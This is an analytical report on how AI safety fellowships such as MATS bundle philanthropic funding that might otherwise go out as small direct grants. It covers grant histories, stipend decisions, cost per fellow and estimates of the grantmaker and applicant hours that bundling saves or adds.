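# Fellowship and Training Programs as Aggregators of Small AI Safety Grants

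## What does it mean for a fellowship to bundle small grants?

AI safety research fellowships are paid, fixed-term placements, usually of two to five months, in which junior researchers work on reducing the risks of advanced AI under someone more experienced. Many rely on philanthropic funding. An organisation or donor makes one large award to the fellowship and leaves its staff to choose the researchers and divide the money into stipends. Some of those researchers could have asked a funder for a few months' salary on their own, and in that sense the fellowship bundles small grants.

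A direct grant is a small grant, usually a few months' salary, that a funder awards to an individual after judging their application. A program grant is one large grant to an organisation, which then chooses who receives stipends from it. In both cases the funder relies on grantmakers, who investigate and recommend grants.

The main argument for bundling is that it saves grantmakers' time. Whether a grant is $15,000 or $1.5 million, a grantmaker has to read the application, work out whether the plan makes sense, ask around about the applicant and write a recommendation. This work is the fixed evaluation cost. A funder that wants to support 120 people directly has to do it more than 120 times, because it also has to evaluate the people it turns down. With a program grant, the funder does it once, though that investigation probably takes longer because an organisation is harder to assess than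 one person's three-month plan. Somebody still has to judge the individuals, but the funder's own staff no longer do.

### The funders

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It mainly spends the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is Good Ventures, and its grantmakers usually find grantees through their own research rather than through applications. Longview Philanthropy advises other wealthy donors and directs most of its money through recommendations to them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Manifund is an open platform where "regrantors", individuals with a budget to give away, choose which grants to make. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a new funder with a great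 deal of money and almost no record in this field.

For years, a junior researcher seeking a direct grant would most likely have applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund with a handful of managers. The LTFF closed in August 2026, and its former host, EA Funds, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund.

Average grant size varies greatly between these funders. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending in 2025 at about $400 million over 226 publicly listed grants, or roughly $1.8 million each. Manifund made 234 grants totaling $6 million, or about $26,000 each. At Coefficient Giving's scale, a three-month salary is very little money for a grantmaker to spend an afternoon evaluating.

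### Two routes to three months' pay

Suppose a software engineer has done one small safety project in her evenings and wants three months' pay to try something more ambitious.

She could apply for a direct grant, and the obvious place to do that now is the Transformative AI Fund, which takes applications all year round. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000, open to individuals as well as organisations. She proposes a project, and a grantmaker judges both the project and her. If the grantmaker approves, the fund pays her and she starts work. Nobody supervises her unless she arranges it herself. The LTFF worked in much the same way. When EA Funds first opened it to applications at any time, four regular managers and a guest were considering requests for $1,000 to $500,000.

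Or she could apply to a fellowship such as MATS, the largest in the field. MATS has fixed deadlines, and applications for the cohort starting on 19 January 2027 were due by 6 September 2026. MATS staff screen the applicants, senior researchers rank those they would like to work with, and a matching process uses these rankings and the applicants' own preferences to decide the offers. MATS pays her stipend, mostly with money from Coefficient Giving, but no grantmaker there has to read her application or know her name. The funder can commit the money long before MATS chooses the fellows. According to Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, the funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, committed $3.4 million in June 2024 for two successive cohorts, the second of which did not start until the following winter.

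Unlike the direct grant, the fellowship also gives her a mentor, a senior researcher who supervises her work. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, employed by MATS, who helps keep the project moving and deal with obstacles. Each mentor works in a stream, a group led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda, such as finding out what goes on inside a neural network or building tests of how well AI systems defend against cyberattacks.

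| | Direct grant | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on her | A grantmaker at the fund | Program staff and mentors |
| Who pays her | The fund | The program, out of a program grant |
| Who supervises her | Nobody, unless she arranges it | A mentor, with a research manager |
| Where the project comes from | Her own proposal | Worked out with the mentor, or set by the mentor |
| When she can start | Whenever the grant comes through | When the cohort starts |

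An applicant for a direct grant needs a project idea. An applicant to MATS mostly has to fit into a stream, and her say over her topic then depends on the mentor. In the summer 2026 cohort, the mentors on the cyber-defence stream assigned the project's direction and let fellows choose the tactics. A much bigger stream, shared between researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere, opened with a session at which dozens of researchers pitched projects. Fellows had about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. They could also pitch their own ideas, but most of the projects on offer came from the mentors.

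The same person sometimes judges applicants on both routes. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, was one of the LTFF managers at the time of the EA Funds announcement, and several MATS alumni name him as their mentor. The two roles probably lead to different choices, because a fund manager is spending donors' money on a project he may never hear about again, while a mentor is choosing someone he will have to meet every week, likely to work on a problem he already cares about.

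Treating a fellowship as a bundle of small grants assumes that fellows would otherwise have applied for direct grants, but some would surely have stayed in a job or a PhD, or entered the field another way. What would have happened without the program (the counterfactual) is hard to observe. A program grant also pays for much that a direct salary grant does not. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 when raising money for the 2026 programs, about twice the stipend for a fellow in the coming winter cohort. The rest has to cover things like housing, computing and staff. A program grant therefore differs from a set of direct grants in what it funds, as well as in the grantmaker hours it saves.

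### MATS

MATS began in late 2021 and grew out of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group concerned with catastrophic risks. Its name originally stood for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. Open Philanthropy was supporting MATS by April 2022 and later funded its third intake through another charity, AI Safety Support. MATS has been an independent charity since 2024. Its *Financial Transparency* lists the donations it has received since then, and Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures gave about $20 million of the $20.9 million in cash it received in 2025.

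MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports 631 participants since the program began. MATS numbers its cohorts. Cohort 5.0 was in winter 2023–24, and cohort 10.0, in summer 2026, was the largest so far, with places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The program used to run twice a year and now runs three times. The first autumn cohort was set for 28 September to 4 December 2026, according to the MATS announcement.

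The main program lasts 10 to 12 weeks, full time, mostly in Berkeley with a smaller group in London. Fellows receive a stipend ($6,400 a month from January 2027), housing, meals, travel, desk space and a computing budget. They do not need previous experience in AI safety. The program has seven tracks, or broad areas of research, ranging from machine-learning experiments and mathematical theory to policy and biosecurity.

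After the main program, a fellow can apply for an extension to continue funded research. MATS marks extensions with a decimal, so 5.1 is the extension of 5.0. They now run for 6 to 12 months, and MATS reports that more than 80% of applicants get one. MATS, rather than the funder, makes this second funding decision too. Someone who joined for three months' pay can therefore receive fifteen months' pay without applying to a philanthropic funder.

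### Other programs

Several other paid fellowships work in a broadly similar way. These are the ones that come up most often, with the funder where known.

- The Anthropic Fellows Program runs for four months, with a weekly stipend. Anthropic provides both the funding and the mentors, and has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025.
- Astra is a five-month fellowship at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, with a monthly stipend. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* names no funder, but 13 of the 34 mentors it lists for strategy and governance work at Coefficient Giving.
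- GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, pays a salary for three months of policy research in London, as GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* sets out. An older statement, GovAI's *Conflict of Interest*, says that most of its funding up to then had come from Open Philanthropy.
- ERA runs a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge with a stipend. It finds mentors for fellows only after accepting them, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, so mentors do not pick the intake as they do at MATS. Open Philanthropy paid for its 2025 fellowships with a grant of $2.3 million.
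- Pivotal, in London, paid a stipend for nine weeks in its mid-2026 cohort, and Pivotal offered up to six months more for strong projects. The next round, from January 2027, is 15 weeks long.
- The PIBBSS Fellowship brings in researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy. The organisation behind it now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. About 20 fellows are due to spend this winter in Cape Town, and PIBBSS pays them monthly and houses them. In 2024 its funders included SFF and the LTFF.
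- LASR Labs, also in London, puts fellows in teams of three or four to write a paper in 13 weeks under one supervisor. LASR Labs gives each of them a sum for living costs, and Open Philanthropy has supported it with a program grant, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program*.

Unlike the other programs, Anthropic's is run by a company that pays for research on its own priorities, has its own staff supervise the work, and hires many of the fellows afterwards. No philanthropic funder has delegated decisions about individual grants to it. The program is still relevant here because a junior researcher choosing where to apply will compare it with MATS and Astra.

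The PIBBSS entry also shows that a single funder can work both ways, since the LTFF gave direct grants to individuals and helped pay for a fellowship that chose its own fellows. Relying on several smaller funders can be precarious. After the 2024 round, PIBBSS said it would open the next one only once it had confirmed the funding, and it had already cut its closing retreat to save money.

Taught courses do not aggregate grants in the sense used here, because they pay no stipend that could replace a small salary grant. The Iliad Intensive, for example, is a London course in the mathematics behind AI alignment. Iliad's *Announcing* promises students office space, meals, and paid travel and housing, whereas a fellowship pays people a wage to do research. Students who do well can go on to a mentored fellowship, so courses still feed people into the programs that do aggregate grants.

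### What is in dispute

Hardly anyone doubts that a funder can support more people per hour of its own staff's time by paying a program than by making small grants itself, but people disagree about what else changes.

When a fellowship bundles small grants, program staff and mentors, rather than grantmakers, select the recipients. It is not obvious that they spend less total time on this than grantmakers would have, or that they choose better.

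Bundling could also affect the range of research. If people enter the field through streams, the agendas of those who agree to be mentors may crowd out ideas that none of them shares. But a beginner's own proposal is often not very good, and a mentor may steer them to something more useful.

After the program, some fellows get an extension and some go straight into jobs. A fellow who wants to continue independently needs a funder willing to assess her as an individual, and the fund that did most of these assessments has just closed.

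## How does the money get from the funder to the fellow?

Most money for MATS starts with a recommendation by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. It then comes from Good Ventures directly or through a charity that holds accounts for donors, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. For the first few years, MATS was not yet a legal entity, so the money went to organisations working with it, one of which paid the fellows.

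### The grants from 2022 to 2026

Before 2024, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity, was the fiscal sponsor of MATS, meaning that it received donations on behalf of MATS, which could not take them itself. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* (2023) records the largest award to BERI for this purpose. AI Safety Support, the other charity, paid the stipends, at least by winter 2023–24. Conjecture, an AI company in London, provided office space and operations for fellows who continued their research there after the main program. It received two awards for this, and Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) records the second.

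The split between charities continued for a while after MATS became independent. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) dates from May 2024, and a month later the funder made an award to MATS itself for the same two cohorts. Smaller awards followed. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that draws on Open Philanthropy's grant data, lists one for an extension, and Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* (2024) covers the research costs of a single cohort.

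| Date | Sum | Legal recipient | Purpose | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2022 | $1,008,127 | BERI | Second cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| Oct 2022 | $457,380 | Conjecture | London extension of a cohort that began in Berkeley | Open Philanthropy |
| Nov 2022 | $1,538,000 | AI Safety Support | Third cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| Nov 2022 | $2,047,268 | BERI | Third cohort | Open Philanthropy |
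| Apr 2023 | $245,000 | Conjecture | London extension of the third cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| Jun 2023 | $1,240,840 | AI Safety Support | Fourth cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| Jun 2023 | $428,942 | BERI | Fourth cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| Nov 2023 | $732,631 | AI Safety Support | Winter 2023–24 (5.0) | Open Philanthropy |
| Nov 2023 | $2,641,368 | BERI | The MATS program | Good Ventures |
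| May 2024 | $2,381,609 | AI Safety Support | Cohorts 6.0 and 7.0 | Open Philanthropy |
| Jun 2024 | $3,382,029 | MATS | Cohorts 6.0 and 7.0 | Open Philanthropy |
| Oct 2024 | $709,567 | AI Safety Support | Extension for up to 10 mentors and fellows | Longterm Wiki |
| Dec 2024 | $660,000 | MATS | Research expenses, winter 2024–25 | Good Ventures |
| 2025 | $2,321,550 | MATS | Research expenses, winter 2024–25 | Open Philanthropy |
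| May 2025 | $23.6 million (reported) | MATS | General support over two years | MATS, for a payment of about half |

The first award came in November 2021, before any of these. The 2025 award for research expenses consists of two grants for the same cohort as the December 2024 award, and may include that award.

Open Philanthropy's awards for MATS from April 2022 to the end of 2024 total about $17.5 million. Several entries combine two or three grants, so Open Philanthropy made at least 22 separate grants in under three years. It did not have to judge individual fellows, but it had to reassess MATS every few months, so it saved less of its grantmakers' time than it would have with a single large grant.

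The amounts also varied widely. The third cohort received about $3.8 million across three recipients, the fourth received about $1.7 million, and the November 2023 awards totaled $3.4 million. BERI may have carried money over from one cohort to the next, which would make the real variation smaller.

### What general support changes

The reported May 2025 award of $23.6 million is more than Open Philanthropy gave MATS in total from April 2022 to the end of 2024. MATS lists a payment of $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving in July 2025, almost exactly half the award, which is consistent with a first annual instalment. The MATS ledger matches the funder's records well where both exist. For example, two payments it lists for 2024, of $3,000,000 and $382,029, add up exactly to the June 2024 award.

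A grant tied to a cohort largely fixes that cohort's size. In the program's own review of winter 2023–24, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report that MATS could not afford to admit as many fellows as its mentors wanted, so its executives rationed places among the mentors. The amount available depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about that cohort's mentors. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues also describe MATS as "greedy" in the technical sense that it concentrates on the next program. They thought it unlikely to save significant money for a later cohort when it could pay for another fellow now, particularly since the applicants it had narrowly rejected were generally quite talented. That seems sensible when the next cohort will bring its own grant, but it leaves little in reserve if that grant is late or small.

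General support lets MATS decide how to divide the money. It can hire staff and rent offices for longer than one cohort, or move funds from the main program into extensions. In 2024, MATS relied on separate awards to extend the research of up to ten people and to cover a cohort's research expenses. With general support, it can pay for both from the same budget. It can also add a cohort without asking for a separate grant, which matters because it has just gone from two cohorts a year to three.

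The funder gives up some control in return. Open Philanthropy could have cut the next cohort grant if it disliked how the last cohort went, but with a two-year grant its main chance to do that is at renewal. MATS staff will presumably keep Open Philanthropy's views in mind until then.

MATS may have continued to receive separate awards after general support began. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures gave it another $8.2 million in 2025 in three payments, one of them two months after the July instalment. MATS does not list what the three payments were for.

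MATS lists no cash donations for 2026. A second instalment would have been due around July, and MATS ran its largest cohort that summer, so the money probably came and the list is out of date. If the two-year grant began in May 2025, it ends in May 2027, just before the summer cohort starts on 1 June.

### Who sets the stipend?

Applicants for direct grants request a specific sum, which the grantmaker can question, whereas fellows receive a rate set by the program. MATS and AI Safety Support set that rate together for winter 2023–24. MATS gave fellows housing support, office space and reimbursements, while AI Safety Support offered a grant to each fellow who completed the program. Formally, these fellows received small individual grants, but the charity that made them had not assessed the fellows as a funder would.

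The award to AI Safety Support for that winter comes to about $11,600 for each of the 63 fellows, or a little under ten weeks' pay at the rate at the time. Most of it probably went to stipends.

That rate was lower than the $40 an hour fellows had received in summer 2023. MATS then asked alumni for the lowest stipend at which they would still have taken part. The average answer was $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour for full-time work, and 35% said they would have come for nothing. Without that 35%, the average was $3,486 a month. MATS and AI Safety Support settled on $4,800 a month, or $30 an hour, which was enough for 85% of the alumni and, as Rocket and colleagues noted, still more than comparable academic programs paid. Constellation then adopted the same rate for its winter programs, so the survey affected pay at two of the field's main employers of junior researchers.

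Some alumni said their figures were so low because they had savings or a job to return to, valued the free housing and food, or had expected to earn little while changing fields. One who would have come unpaid still thought the stipend was useful as a sign of "a serious programme that expects to get serious people".

MATS admitted two problems with the survey. Alumni answered knowing how valuable the program had turned out to be for them, which an applicant cannot know. The survey also has survivorship bias, because anyone who had found the stipend too low would not have joined and so could not be surveyed. MATS replied that these caveats would apply however high the stipend was. That is true, but the survey still misses the people who stay away. The survey is good evidence that most past fellows would have come for less, but much weaker evidence for MATS's conclusion that it could cut the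 stipend without jeopardising the talent of its applicant pool. A survey of people who had turned down an offer, or started an application and dropped it, would have been more informative. MATS had heard of one person whom the lower rate deterred.

The stipend cut made room for about 18 more fellows. This figure looks a little high, since a stipend budget that pays 63 people at $30 an hour would pay about 47 at $40, or 16 fewer, and each extra fellow also needs housing and a desk. Still, roughly a quarter of the cohort owed their places to the lower rate.

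Whether that was a good trade depends on who was put off by the lower stipend. MATS believed that most of its expected impact came from its most promising applicants. Some of them would also have had the best-paid alternatives, and 21% of that winter's fellows said they would otherwise have been working at a technology company outside alignment. If MATS lost even one or two exceptional people, 18 more good ones might not make up for it. But MATS accepted only 15% of its 429 applicants, so it was turning away many people it thought well of.

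MATS has since reversed the cut, at least before adjusting for inflation. It offered $5,000 a month in its call for a 2026 cohort, and from January 2027 it will pay $6,400 a month, or $40 an hour by the conversion it used in its review.

### What does a fellow cost?

The cost per fellow differs widely depending on how it is calculated. The divisor in the last two rows below is 200 because MATS was supporting 100 fellows twice a year when Kidd was raising money for the 2026 programs.

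| Basis | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|
| Kidd's estimate for one additional fellow | $40,800 |
| Stipend and compute budget on current terms | $43,200 |
| Both awards of November 2023, divided by 63 fellows | about $53,600 |
| One year of the general support grant, divided by 200 | about $59,000 |
| All cash MATS received in 2025, divided by 200 | about $104,000 |

The general support grant comes to $11.8 million a year, or $59,000 for each of 200 fellows. MATS now offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of compute (paid use of AI models and hardware). That leaves about $16,000 per fellow for housing, meals, travel, offices and a share of staff costs, which would not cover much over three months in Berkeley.

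Most fellows probably do not use their whole compute budget. Three months of stipend and compute came to $39,000 under the terms of the 2026 call. Kidd's estimate of $40,800 would leave only $1,800 to house and feed a fellow, so either he assumed much lower spending on compute or his figure predates the current allowance.

The $59,000 excludes other donors and the funder's other payments to MATS, so the last row is much higher. That row is also imperfect because MATS may receive money well before spending it. In 2024 MATS took in about $6.2 million in cash, but Impala's *MATS RESEARCH INC* puts its operating budget for that year at around $2.9 million. Some of the cash received in 2025 surely paid for 2026 expenses.

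Extensions are another large omission. If the stipend stays at the current monthly rate, a six-month extension costs $38,400 in pay alone, twice the main program's stipend. The October 2024 award suggests a similar scale, at about $71,000 a person if all ten places were filled. MATS grants most extension requests, so extensions could easily cost as much as the main program.

MATS has also grown since the grant was made. Kidd planned for 120 fellows in each of the winter and summer cohorts of 2026, plus a new autumn cohort. Divided among the 240 winter and summer fellows alone, the general support comes to $49,000 each. If all 240 received the current stipend and spent their full compute budgets, that would take $10.4 million of the $11.8 million. The remaining $1.4 million would not be enough for housing, extensions and the autumn cohort.

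A direct grant for the same three months at the same pay would cost a funder $19,200, or $43,200 with the same compute budget. The program therefore costs at least $16,000 more per fellow, or about $3.2 million a year for 200 fellows. Housing and supervision account for much of the difference.

### Other programs' budgets

Other fellowships are much smaller. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* lists $1,686,290 for the 2025 PIBBSS summer fellowship. If the fellowship had about 20 fellows, as many as are due in Cape Town this winter, it cost around $84,000 per fellow. That is well above the $59,000 for MATS, but the grant may have covered costs that MATS pays for from other awards. A small program also spreads its staff and organising costs over fewer people.

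Open Philanthropy gave ERA $2.3 million for its 2025 fellowships, which is closer to what MATS used to receive for a cohort. At the lower end, a summer fellowship run by the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative received $350,000, and one at the University of Chicago received $244,728.

All four of these grants were for a specific year or summer, as MATS's were until 2025. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, was awarded $25.6 million in general support in June 2025, an arrangement closer to MATS's current one. The smaller fellowships still have to go back to the funder for each round.

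MATS is harder to compare with a program funded by a company. Anthropic pays for its Fellows Program itself, so there is no grant to divide by the number of fellows. The same is true of the newer Anthropic Residency, which cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) describes as a paid research placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. A budget for stipends would leave out part of the cost of such a program, because the company's researchers spend working hours on supervision and its fellows may use models and computing that it already owns.

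### Relying on one funder

MATS depends on Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) more than it used to. In 2024, Coefficient Giving supplied about 65% of the cash MATS received. Another $1.5 million came from BERI, but much of that was probably also Coefficient Giving's money, since BERI had received funds from it for MATS only months earlier. Counting all of BERI's contribution would raise the 2024 share to 89%. In 2025 the share was 96% even without BERI. Donors listed separately are therefore not always independent funders. The clearest example is from before 2024, when three organisations received grants for MATS and Open Philanthropy was paying all of them.

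In June 2023 Open Philanthropy funded AI Safety Support under its work on building a community concerned with catastrophic risks, and BERI, for the same cohort, under its work on AI risk. If different grantmakers handled the two awards, MATS had more than one person to persuade. But a change in the priorities of Open Philanthropy as a whole, or of its donors, would affect funding from both areas.

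MATS has looked for money elsewhere. In his public appeal, Kidd invited donations for the autumn cohort, for larger winter and summer cohorts, and for a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $289,000 in 2025 and the Cooperative AI Foundation gave $68,294. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, was the largest independent donor in 2024, with $584,000, but does not appear among the donors for 2025. Cash from donors other than Coefficient Giving and BERI fell from about $706,000 in 2024 to $430,000 in 2025, while Coefficient Giving's contribution rose fivefold. At Kidd's cost per fellow, $430,000 pays for ten or eleven fellows.

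AI companies have mainly given access to their products, which cannot cover living costs such as rent. OpenAI provided subscriptions and coding tools that MATS values at $120,000, and Google gave credits worth $100,000. Together, these gifts would cover the full compute budgets of about nine fellows.

Coefficient Giving's size also makes it harder to attract other donors. Kidd's appeal described MATS as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving", which gives smaller donors a reason to look elsewhere. If Coefficient Giving would have paid for the extra fellow anyway, a gift of $40,800 mostly saves Coefficient Giving money. The gift adds a fellow only if MATS wants to grow beyond what its main funder will support. Kidd argued that it does, citing the planned expansion, but a donor would also need to know how Coefficient Giving responds when others give more.

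When a fund stops making direct grants, the loss falls on individual applicants, some of whom can try another funder. But if Coefficient Giving did not renew its support for MATS, the program's other 2025 donors could pay for less than a tenth of a 120-person cohort.

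## How much grantmaker time does bundling save?

Suppose A people apply for funding and a grantmaker needs t hours, on average, to judge each of them. Direct grants then cost the funder A × t hours. With a program grant, the funder spends P hours investigating the organisation, and program staff and mentors spend s hours on each of the same applicants. This gives two different savings:

- The funder saves A × t − P hours.
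- Total evaluation work falls by A × (t − s) − P hours.

If the program is as thorough as the funder would have been, s equals t and total work rises by P, because someone now has to evaluate the program as well as the applicants. Total work falls only if the program can judge applicants faster than the funder, which it may well do because its applicants arrive in one batch and its mentors already know the subject.

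Applicants' time is a third term. If a program application takes b hours and a direct one takes d, applicants as a group spend A × (b − d) more hours under bundling. This time is easy to leave out because it is unpaid.

### Hours per grant

The LTFF has published enough data to estimate t. In Zhang (2023), *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, the fund's managers reported evaluating more than 1,000 applications and recommending over 300 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. One of them put the fund's capacity at about 1.5 full-time staff. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is 3,600 hours over the 16 months, or about 3.6 hours per application and 12 hours per grant.

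The fund was under strain at the time. Its median response took about a month, and usually a single manager evaluated an application before the chair checked it quickly. The managers might have preferred to spend longer on each application. But they also spent some of their hours on fundraising and other work, so the 3.6 figure is too high.

As an outsider, the same manager guessed that one Open Philanthropy team, which worked on building the community concerned with the long-term future, made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight staff. That is about 34 hours per grant, although the team's grants were much larger.

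P is harder to estimate. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes a typical investigation as lasting one to three months and taking about 20 hours of the potential grantee's time, but gives no figure for the funder's staff time. An estimate of 100 hours seems reasonable for a program the funder already knows.

An estimate based on spending per grantmaker is much higher. Mendel (2025) wrote in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that the technical AI safety team at Coefficient Giving would make over $140 million in grants that year with three investigators. That is about $26,000 for each hour an investigator worked. At that rate, the $23.6 million general support grant to MATS would have taken about 900 hours. Very large grants surely take fewer hours per dollar than average, so 900 hours is best treated as an upper limit.

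### The funder's saving on one cohort

According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, the program had 2,203 applicants and made 126 offers for its summer 2026 cohort. A funder judging all 2,203 applicants at the LTFF's pace would have needed about 7,900 hours, or more than four years of one grantmaker's time. Subtracting 100 hours for the program grant leaves a saving of about 7,800 hours.

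The result depends heavily on t and hardly at all on P.

| Hours per applicant (t) | Funder's saving if P = 100 | Funder's saving if P = 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100 | 1,300 |
| 3.6 | 7,800 | 7,000 |
| 10 | 21,900 | 21,100 |

But these figures all assume that 2,203 people would have applied for direct grants, which is very unlikely. The LTFF received just over half that many applications in 16 months, across every topic it funded. It also approved about 30% of applications, while MATS made offers to under 6% of applicants. At the LTFF's approval rate, a funder would need about 420 applications to find 126 people to support, and judging them would take about 1,500 hours. Bundling would then save the funder 1,400 hours per cohort. If the funder instead spent 34 hours per grant, as the Open Philanthropy team did, bundling would save about 4,200 hours.

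A saving of 1,400 to 4,200 hours is more believable than 7,800. That is roughly one to two and a half years of one grantmaker's work for each cohort of that size.

A fellow costs the funder at least $16,000 more than a direct grant with the same pay and compute budget, or about $2 million for 126 fellows. That is roughly $500 to $1,400 for every grantmaker hour saved. This would be far too much to pay for time alone, but the extra money also covers housing and supervision.

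Like evaluation, administering a grant takes no less work when the grant is small. In 2024, Coefficient Giving took a median of 22 days to pay individuals once a grant reached formal approval, the same as for American charities. It does not normally ask grantees for written reports, but the law often requires it or its funding partners to collect them from individuals. One grant to MATS replaces the payment and reporting paperwork for more than a hundred individual grants.

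Coefficient Giving would probably not have made these direct grants. The LTFF manager expected that if the fund's grantees had applied to Open Philanthropy instead, most would have waited many months or been told it had no time to evaluate them. Where that is true, the program grant saves no grantmaker time but pays for people the funder would not otherwise have funded.

A funder could also save the same hours by making one large grant to a fund that gives direct grants, as Open Philanthropy used to do with the LTFF. Saving time is therefore a reason to delegate small grants to somebody, but choosing a fellowship in particular has to be justified by mentoring or better selection.

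### Does total work fall?

MATS used software to screen and score the summer 2026 applicants before mentors saw any of them (MATS, 2026). That left 804 people for the mentors, who invited 519 to an interview or a work test. MATS has not published the hours this took, so this estimate is a guess. It assumes that each of the 804 applied to three streams and that each stream spent 15 minutes on each application. It also assumes that interviews and work tests took 90 minutes of a mentor's time per person invited, and that MATS staff spent 500 hours running the whole process. The total would be about 1,900 hours, or 15 for each offer.

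That is far less than the 7,900 hours a funder would have spent on the same applicants. But most of the saving comes from using software for the early sifting, which a funder could also do. Total work is higher than the 1,500 hours needed to make 126 direct grants at the LTFF's rates.

*Hiring Retrospective* (OscarD, 2023) reports that in 2023, before such software was common, the Cambridge fellowship ERA received 631 applications, held 80 interviews of about half an hour, and accepted 31 fellows. If reading each application took half an hour, ERA spent about 355 hours, or 11 to 12 per fellow, compared with the LTFF's 12 hours per grant. Two of these three estimates depend on assumed reading times, so the close agreement is partly luck. Still, they suggest that finding one person worth funding takes 10 to 15 hours whether a grantmaker or a fellowship does it, and that bundling shifts this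 work to the fellowship without reducing it much.

Mentors do almost 1,400 of the 1,900 hours of work in the MATS estimate, which is about 14 hours for each of 100 mentors. Their time may be as scarce as a grantmaker's.

Fellowships also duplicate each other's work, because the same people apply to several. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes that fellowships write letters of recommendation for promising candidates they turn down, so that the next program can spend less time evaluating them. This would only work if all the big programs adopted it, and none gains much by adopting it first.

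### The applicants' time

According to *Applying to MATS* (MATS, 2026), most people finished the general application for the summer 2026 cohort in one to two hours. Those who get further spend much longer. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), an applicant in a winter 2026 fellowship round, logged 22 hours on MATS without receiving an offer: 4 on the general application, 13 on forms for particular streams, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test.

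The early stages of the application process have since become longer. For the January 2027 cohort, MATS told applicants to set aside a few hours for the first form, and those who reach the coding assessment need three to five hours for it.

Suppose that in summer 2026 every applicant spent 1.5 hours on the first form, the 804 who reached the mentors spent another 8 hours on stream applications and tests, and the 519 invited further spent another 4 hours. Applicants would have spent about 11,800 hours, or 94 per offer. A direct grant needs one form and perhaps some follow-up questions, so 3 hours per applicant is a fair guess. The table combines the three terms and shows direct grants for both the full pool and the 420 applicants a fund like the LTFF would have needed.

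| Hours spent by | Direct grants, 2,203 applicants | Direct grants, 420 applicants | Program grant, 2,203 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | 7,900 | 1,500 | 100 |
| Program staff and mentors | 0 | 0 | 1,900 |
| Applicants | 6,600 | 1,300 | 11,800 |
| Total | 14,500 | 2,800 | 13,800 |

Under the program grant, applicants do about six times as much work as everyone else combined. Other fellowships look similar. *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* estimates that applicants to another program spend 2 to 4 hours each, or 57 to 114 hours for each place. Organisers can also badly underestimate the time applicants need. ERA asked people to spend no more than two hours on its 2023 form, but the 17 fellows who answered a survey had spent 6.8 hours on average, and one had spent 20.

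Bundling is only partly responsible for this. Applicants' total hours are high mostly because many people compete for each place, and a fund that offered individuals the same money, housing and supervision would presumably attract many applicants too. Some applicants also benefit from applying, for example by getting practice at proposing a research project. But a funder that counts only its own hours will greatly underestimate how much time the arrangement takes.

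### Is grantmaker time scarce?

Saving a grantmaker 1,400 hours matters little unless they have something better to do with the time. Luke Muehlhauser, who manages grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, argued in May 2026 that they do. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), he expected a new hire to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. With one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving had closed a request for proposals (an open call for applications) so that staff could find founders and help them start new projects. If Muehlhauser's lower figure is right, a grantmaker could move about $23 million in 1,400 hours.

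In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worldwide work full time investigating and recommending AI safety grants, but he spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. His own experience is better evidence. In two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw proposals rejected or left waiting mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly, even though they might well have deserved funding.

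Mendel reported that his team tripled its staff in a year and roughly tripled its grants, with no obvious drop in how much good each dollar did. If the extra grantmakers had only been funding marginal proposals, the average should have fallen. However, the team was judging its own grants, most of which were less than a year old.

All three were also trying to persuade people to become grantmakers, and Muehlhauser and Mendel were advertising jobs on their own teams. Muehlhauser's post drew several good objections.

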